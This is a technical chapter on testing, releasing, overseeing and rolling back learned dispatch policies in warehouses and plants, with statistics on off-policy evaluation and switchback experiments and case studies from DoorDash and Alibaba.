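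According to internal Amazon documents, recommendations were not enough without enforcement, and nobody could measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers kept changing its output. Amazon disputes the story's main premise. It says that the software is in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still make the final decisions, and that some of the quoted material comes from an early planning document.

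If a plant blocked all overrides to address the measurement problem, it would lose the ones based on better information. Zalando avoided both problems by blocking overrides for randomly chosen products and allowing them for others.

Amazon researchers Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a more cooperative design in *Learning to Staff*. They trained a policy on logs from nearly 42,000 hours of package sorting. It suggests how to move workers between stations, and a manager can change or reject the suggestion. The policy improved simulated throughput by 2.4% compared with replaying the managers' recorded decisions. They caution that this doesn't prove the policy is better than the managers, because it can react when the simulator departs from the real warehouse, while the recorded decisions are fixed. They also note that a very detailed model of the warehouse makes recommendations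 harder for people to interpret or override.

### Alarm load and manual skill

An operator can overrule a bad decision only if they notice it in time. Under ISA-18.2, a US standard for managing alarms in process plants, about six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator and about 12 is the most one operator can manage. The detector in the previous section would produce 105 false warnings an hour.

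Delays grow faster than the number of alarms. Suppose alarms arrive at random and one operator takes four minutes to deal with each. At six alarms an hour, the operator is busy 40% of the time, and an alarm waits 1.3 minutes on average. At 12 an hour, the operator is busy 80% of the time, and the average wait is eight minutes. In eight minutes, a jam that began as one stuck pallet could fill a loop.

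One blocked loop can set off separate alarms for full queues, missing pallets, late orders and unfamiliar states. The rule for a blocked loop should combine these alarms into one message to the technician. Events that need no human action belong in the log.

Automation also gives staff less practice at the work they have to do when it fails, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. If a plant needs manual dispatching four times a year and four crews share the shifts equally, each crew does it once a year on average and has a 32% chance of not doing it at all in a given year. Crews will probably have to take over when the plant already has other problems.

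The policy for the Hitachi conveyor makes 2,100 choices an hour, so a crew taking manual control would have to make fewer, broader ones, such as closing a loop, fixing each loop's share of new loads or slowing the incoming points while a heuristic picks the storage points. Crews can practise these choices on a simulator, starting from the congested states that engineers saved to test the fallback. Practising on the real conveyor in a quiet hour helps crews learn the controls but doesn't prepare them for a jam.

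### When the policy assigns work to people

A dispatcher that decides which person does a task may fall under the EU's AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A dispatcher that sends pallets to storage points raises few questions of employment law.

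The wording probably covers giving urgent orders to the workers with the fastest picking records, but probably not giving the next order to any free worker. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile individuals.

An employer that uses a high-risk system must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties for this category from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

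UCLA Anderson Review reports a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse in which workers were more productive, and thought the process fairer, when an algorithm rather than a person seemed to assign their tasks. They valued equal treatment, which is harder to offer once the software takes individual differences into account. Amazon's managers complained that their system ignored those differences. In the EU, a version of that system that assigned tasks by each worker's strengths and weaknesses would probably be classed as high-risk, and supervisors would need the power to overrule it.

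## Testing, releasing and retraining a policy in stages

A fallback heuristic limits the damage when a learned policy fails, but a failure does less damage if engineers find it before the policy controls the whole plant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends a staged release. The policy is first tested offline and goes into full operation only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback (returning to an earlier version). The following table adapts this sequence to a factory or warehouse.

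| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests in a simulator | How the policy handles breakdowns, peaks and lost messages | Anything the simulator gets wrong | A forbidden command gets through, or the old heuristic does better in a scenario the plant expects |
| Replay on logs | Whether real data pass correctly through the interface | What would have followed a different choice | Wrong units or identifiers, or frequent decisions with no valid action |
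| Shadow mode | Response times and valid choices on live data | States the policy would create itself | More late or inadmissible decisions than the agreed limit |
| One area under supervision | Whether commands work and staff can take over | How the policy behaves when it runs the whole site | A jam caused by the policy, or a failed handover |
| Live comparison | The effect on output under current conditions | Rare events and other seasons | Lateness or another protected measure gets worse, or the gain is too small to pay for the upkeep |
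| Wider release | Performance over months and across sites | What the old dispatcher would have achieved, unless it still runs some of the time | One site does worse than before, or an alarm has no explanation |

The team should set the exact limits before each stage begins, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for robots. Otherwise, after a year of work on a policy, the team may be tempted to explain away a marginal result.

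### Stress tests in the simulator

A stress test puts the policy through situations that are rare in normal operation, such as a closed loop or a day with twice the usual orders. It should include the real adapter, action mask and fallback, because many faults arise between components. *Physical AI* suggests injecting outdated readings, duplicated requests and lost acknowledgements. It also suggests freezing a monitoring program while its heartbeat, the regular signal that it is running, continues. The equivalent for a dispatcher is a policy server that stops sending decisions but still reports that it is healthy. The fallback should take over when decisions stop arriving, even if the heartbeat continues.

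A few successful runs are weak evidence that a policy is reliable. If a policy passes 20 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. Running that many tests is practical in simulation, but the limit then applies only to the scenarios in the simulator. The team also has to keep these scenarios out of training and tuning, or passing them is no longer independent evidence.

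### Replay and off-policy evaluation

Replay sends recorded plant data through the adapter and the policy, which tests the interface well. But if the new policy picks a different storage point from the old dispatcher, the next record still shows the result of the old choice.

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the new policy's performance from the log anyway. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains the main methods. Importance weighting counts a logged run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to make the same decisions:

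Ĵ = (1/n) × Σ w_i R_i

w_i = product over all decisions t in run i of π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here n is the number of runs, R_i is the return of run i, and π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new dispatchers choose the logged action.

Suppose the old dispatcher sends each load to storage point 1 with probability 0.8 and to point 2 with probability 0.2, while the new policy would use 0.3 and 0.7. Each load is a run with one decision, and the result is the time it takes to store it.

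| Storage point | Logged loads | Seconds per load | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 30 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 90 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 140 |

The estimate is (90 + 140) / 10 = 23 seconds, which is the correct average for the new policy. But it is unreliable when the sample is small. If three of the ten loads had gone to point 2 by chance, the estimate would be 28.9 seconds. If only one had, it would be 17.1 seconds, which is less than the time at either point.

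The method fails if the old dispatcher was deterministic. If it had always used point 1, every load would have a weight of 0.3, and the estimate would be 9 seconds. That estimate would leave out the 70% of the new policy's decisions that use point 2, because the log would contain no data on them. Hitachi's Medium and High heuristics make no random choices, so their logs have this gap in every state. A plant can fill the gap by letting the dispatcher occasionally pick another permitted action at random and recording the probability of each choice.

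Long runs cause a different problem, because the weights multiply across decisions. Rawat gives an example with 12 logged runs of four decisions each. The old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one is deterministic, so a decision has a weight of 2 if the logged action is the one the new policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. Only one run matched the new policy at all four decisions. It received a weight of 16 and determined the whole estimate, which was 2.97 when the true value was 2.05.

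Even similar policies are hard to compare over many decisions. If the old dispatcher chooses between two storage points with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy with 0.8 and 0.2, the average squared weight grows at every decision by a factor of

0.8² / 0.9 + 0.2² / 0.1 ≈ 1.11

After 500 decisions, about an hour at one incoming point on the Hitachi conveyor, it reaches roughly 10²³. The estimate would then depend on a few extremely rare hours that the log almost certainly doesn't contain.

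Other methods predict the value of each action, or reweight the log by how often each state would occur, instead of multiplying weights over the whole run. These methods need a log that covers the states the new policy would visit. In a pricing simulation, Rawat used predicted values to rank six policies. With a log of purely random discounts, the ranking was no better than chance (a correlation of −0.04 with the true order). With a log from seven different past policies, the correlation was 0.70. Random discounts average out, so customers never got used to a consistently low discount, as they would have under the best policy. Random dispatching could cause the same problem on a conveyor by spreading pallets evenly. A plant that has used several heuristics may therefore have a more useful log than one that adds random choices to a single heuristic.

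Off-policy evaluation is reasonable for discarding weak candidates, but it isn't strong enough evidence to release a dispatcher.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode the policy receives live data, but the old dispatcher still makes every decision. This shows whether the policy responds in time, whether its choices are admissible, and how often they differ from the old dispatcher's. In a week, the conveyor would supply about 350,000 decisions to examine.

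The shadow log contains no states that the new policy created. Suppose storage point 7 has only two pallets on the way because the old heuristic prefers other points. The new policy might choose point 7 for 40 loads in a row, because its choices aren't carried out and so never lengthen the queue. If it were in control, the queue would grow after the first few loads, and the policy might then switch to another point or keep choosing point 7 and cause a jam. The shadow log can't distinguish a policy that would adapt from one that wouldn't, so it can make a good policy look likely to cause jams or hide the faults of a bad one.

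The policy's memory causes a related problem. The past steps in a Hitachi model's input would contain another dispatcher's actions, as they would after a fallback. Replacing those actions with the policy's own choices would not help, because the recorded states didn't result from those choices.

Engineers can partly make up for this by loading saved snapshots into the simulator and letting the policy run from each one for an hour. This shows the effects of the policy's decisions, as far as the simulator is accurate. Engineers can test the effects that the simulator gets wrong only by giving the policy live control.

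### One area under supervision

The first live trial should be small enough for staff to watch and easy to reverse. On the conveyor, the policy could control one of the four incoming points during a quiet shift. Staff should also take back control at least once to test the handover before they need it.

A policy that works at one point may still fail when it runs all four. During the single-point test, the other three dispatchers spread their loads as before, which may hide the new policy's mistakes. Once all four use it, they may choose the same attractive storage point at the same moment.

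*Physical AI* recommends expanding a trial only after it has covered enough of the intended working conditions, and examining the results separately for each hardware configuration. A better average could hide a decline at one site with older equipment.

### Why splitting jobs at random misleads

Assigning each job at random to the old or the new policy and comparing the results may not measure the benefit accurately. Jobs in a plant share machines and queues, so the policy used for one job can affect others, unlike in a medical trial where one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient.

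Suppose ten six-minute jobs are waiting for one machine. The new policy sets the priority scores for half of them, and its scores happen to be higher, so the machine runs those five first.

| | Average finish |
|---|---|
| Five jobs scored by the new policy | 18 minutes |
| Five jobs scored by the old policy | 48 minutes |
| All ten jobs, whichever policy scores them | 33 minutes |

The test appears to show a saving of 30 minutes, but the average would still be 33 minutes if the new policy scored all ten jobs. The comparison can also understate the benefit. If the new policy relieves a crowded loop, loads under the old policy travel faster too.

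Splitting machines instead of jobs between policies doesn't remove the bias. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) describes servers where each new task joins the shortest queue. When experimenters speed up some servers, those attract more tasks and the others get fewer than before. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) reports the same kind of bias in data networks and finds switchback experiments more reliable.

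### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment alternates the whole site between two policies over time. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, define it as a series of coin flips. A flip at the start of each block of time decides which policy runs until the next block. Every job in the plant is then under the same policy, so the two policies don't compete for machines. Random assignment also prevents one policy from always running during the morning rush.

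The remaining difficulty is carryover, the effect of one block on the next. If the new policy leaves a jam behind, the old one has to clear it. Bojinov and colleagues assume that such effects last at most m periods and define the quantity of interest as

τ = 1/(T − m) × Σ [Y_t(new for the last m + 1 periods) − Y_t(old for the last m + 1 periods)]

where T is the number of periods, Y_t is the result in period t, and the sum runs from t = m + 1 to T. A period soon after a switch reveals neither of the two results, because both policies have influenced it.

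For example, suppose the conveyor moves 4,600 pallets an hour under the new policy and 4,500 under the old one, but throughput stays at the previous level for half an hour after each switch. The true difference is 100 pallets an hour. The table shows what you would estimate by simply comparing block averages.

| Design | Measured difference |
|---|---|
| Two-hour blocks, strictly alternating | 50 |
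| Two-hour blocks, assigned by coin flip | 75 |
| Eight-hour blocks, assigned by coin flip | 94 |
| Two-hour blocks, first half hour discarded | 100 |

Discarding the start of each block seems best here, but it can introduce another bias. If every switch happens at a shift change, the analysis never includes the first half hour of a shift. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that when the effect in the discarded periods differs substantially from the effect elsewhere, discarding nothing and using long blocks is better. The best block length then grows with the cube root of the experiment's duration, and so does the precision. An experiment eight times as long would use blocks twice as long and have half the error.

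Longer blocks also mean fewer coin flips, so the result depends more on chance. To detect a difference Δ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

independent blocks, where σ is the standard deviation between blocks. Hitachi's best offline model beat its source heuristic by 47 pallets an hour in simulation. With the simulator's hourly standard deviation of 62, the average over a two-hour block varies by about 44, and 14 blocks per policy would be enough, or 56 hours in total. If changing demand raised the deviation to 300, each policy would need about 640 blocks, and the test would take three and a half months. A gain of 1% can be worth having and still be very hard to confirm.

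A company with several similar warehouses can shorten the test by randomizing each site separately, a design that *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops. A model of the queue can also make estimates from the same switchback data more accurate. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* for prices that influence how many customers join a single queue. For instance, they measured how long the server was idle instead of counting customers. A plant with many connected machines would need a more complicated model.

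If the fallback takes over for 40 minutes during one of the new policy's blocks, the analysis should still count those minutes towards the new policy, because excluding them would remove its worst moments. The team can stop the test at any time because of harm, but it should not stop as soon as the benefit looks significant, since repeated checks will eventually produce a significant result by chance.

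Switchback tests suit conveyors and robot fleets, where a policy's effects fade within hours. A wafer lot can spend weeks or months in a chip plant, so each test block would have to last about that long to avoid carryover from the previous policy, and a year would have room for only a few blocks.

### DoorDash's switchback experiment

The best published live test of a learned dispatching component comes from food delivery, not from a factory or warehouse. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a policy at DoorDash that adjusts the settings of an existing optimiser. The optimiser assigns couriers, balancing fast delivery against batching (one courier carrying several orders). About every 20 seconds, the policy multiplies each store's weight on speed by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. This narrow parameter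 tuning gives the policy the same degree of authority as in the waiting-threshold example from Applied Materials.

The team trained the policy offline on logs collected for the purpose. For about two days, the system chose multipliers at random in 0.5% of regions, redrawn every two hours. For another two days, it chose half the multipliers at random and took the other half from a first trained policy. The two periods produced about 3.5 million records while affecting only around 20 regions at a time. Before release, the team also confirmed that the policy chose lower multipliers, as expected, when the training reward gave more weight to efficiency.

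The live test covered about 4,000 regions over two weeks. Every two hours, the system randomly assigned each region to the learned policy or the fixed weight. The analysis used data on normal variation to reduce noise.

| Measure | Fixed weight | Estimated effect of the policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's active time per delivery | 1,163.0 s | −1.26 s | 0.019 |
| Courier's wait at the store | 277.1 s | −0.86 s | 0.004 |
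| Share of orders batched | 47.52% | +0.50 points | below 0.001 |
| Time from order to delivery | 1,956.0 s | +0.97 s | 0.264 |
| Deliveries more than 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.01 points | 0.237 |

The efficiency gains are real but small, with active time falling by about 0.1%. There is fairly strong evidence that customers didn't suffer, because the p-value of 0.264 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to +2.7 seconds on a 33-minute delivery. The p-value alone would not be enough to show this. Lateness at dinner time also improved slightly (p = 0.040), but this is weak evidence because it is one of ten results.

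Wu and colleagues monitored carryover but published no figures for it. Couriers may also cross between regions under different policies, so the design reduces interference but may not remove it. Rawat found that improvements over live controls range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while simulations and tests on past data often show gains of tens of percent.

### DeepStock at Alibaba

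*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger release, but of a policy that reorders stock. The policy typically decides every four or seven days how much of a product to buy for a warehouse, so it has far more time than a dispatcher. A classical formula converts the policy's output into an order equal to a target stock level minus the stock on hand or on its way. The main measure is turnover time, the average number of days a unit stays in stock.

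Alibaba released the policy in steps, and the quality of the evidence varies between them.

| Period | What the policy controlled | Comparison | Change in turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of international products | Change relative to the other 90% | −9.53 days |
| April 2025 | All international and 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old algorithm | −1 day international, −2 days domestic |
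| July–August 2025 | International products | Same months of 2024 | −20% |

The pilot's large gain is probably not representative, because the company picked products with obvious problems, some of which would likely have improved anyway.

The April result is a more credible estimate of the typical effect, and there was no noticeable change in how often products ran out. But the comparison is between real results for the new policy and simulated results for the old one, so any error in the simulator becomes part of the measured gain. Simulating the new policy too, and comparing the simulation with its real results, would show how large the error is. Leaving a randomly chosen group of products on the old algorithm would have been better still.

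The year-on-year comparison is the weakest of the three because suppliers, products and demand can all change in a year, and it can't separate those changes from the policy's effect. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure mainly as a sign that performance stayed stable while the company retrained the policy. By October 2025, the policy managed every combination of product and warehouse, more than one million in total.

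DeepStock is therefore strong evidence that a learned policy can run at scale, but only moderate evidence of how much it helps. Neither DeepStock nor the DoorDash test fills the gap that Mayerhoff and Schmidt found in live production control.

### Retraining as a new release

A retrained policy can have new faults even if its code hasn't changed, so it has to pass through the stages again. A drift alarm, a planned change in the plant, a new objective or a fixed schedule may trigger retraining. Alibaba aims to retrain DeepStock every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. On that schedule, a week in shadow mode and a two-week switchback would take up almost half the time before the next retraining. A plant might therefore save the full live comparison for major changes, and put routine updates through only the automated tests, a few days in shadow mode and a supervised start.

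Before retraining, engineers need to know why performance fell. *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for deteriorating equipment. If a storage point slows down because of a worn motor, a retrained policy may send it fewer pallets. Throughput then recovers somewhat and the alarm stops, so nobody replaces the motor.

The new training data also depend on the policy that was running. If the policy avoided storage point 12 all year, the log won't show that a repair has made point 12 the fastest. Similarly, DeepStock's sales records don't show how many customers wanted a product after it ran out, so the team has to estimate that demand from the time of day when stock ran out. A dispatcher can keep its log informative by choosing randomly among permitted actions a small share of the time. Random dispatching reduced the Hitachi conveyor's throughput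 by about 5% in simulation, so making 1% of choices at random might reduce it by around 0.05%.

Human overrides also bias the data. Suppose the policy keeps filling loop 2, and an operator diverts the last few pallets just before the loop jams. If the log records only the policy's choices and the good outcome, retraining will reward the policy for nearly causing a jam. Deleting every run with an override would remove many of the hardest cases. The execution layer's decision records help because they keep the policy's intended action separate from any human intervention.

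A policy retrained in late September on a 90-day window has no December data. The team should therefore keep a fixed set of test cases from past peaks and breakdowns, and reject any version that has become worse at them.

### Keeping versions together

A model works only with the preprocessing it was trained with. Suppose the software scales inventory by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation. The old model's training data had an average of 50 loads and a standard deviation of 10, so an inventory of 60 became +1, slightly fuller than usual. In the new training data, the average is 80 and the standard deviation is still 10, so the same inventory should become −2, unusually empty. If someone installs the new model but leaves the old scaling in place, the model will receive +1 instead. The input checks won't catch the mistake because every value is still within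 its range.

*Physical AI* treats a release as a bundle of everything that produced the test results, including the model, preprocessing, adapters, firmware and calibration. For a dispatcher, the bundle should also contain the action mask, the warning thresholds and the version of the MES or WMS interface. Each bundle needs one version number, which the system writes into every decision record. The software should not start if the parts don't match.

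### Rolling back when the plant has changed

Rollback restores the previous bundle, but that bundle may no longer fit the plant. If the warehouse has added a storage point since the last release, the conveyor's state has 46 numbers instead of 44, and the old model can't accept it as input. Dropping the two extra numbers would let the model run, but it would never use the new point, and its pallet counts would no longer add up. An update to the WMS can also make the old adapter unusable.

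After every change to the layout, interfaces or equipment, engineers should run the previous bundle through the acceptance tests again. If it fails, they can repair and retest it, or remove it from the rollback options. Removing it leaves only the fallback heuristic, which therefore needs the same tests. Even if the old policy still runs, conditions may have drifted enough that the heuristic would do better. Simulating both from the plant's current state can help the team choose.

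Restoring the older policy doesn't undo what the newer one did. If the newer policy left 200 pallets circling in loop 2, the older one has to start from there, possibly in a state that never came up in its training or earlier use. It may be safer to have the heuristic or the staff clear the loop first, and then return control to the older policy in one area before the rest of the site.
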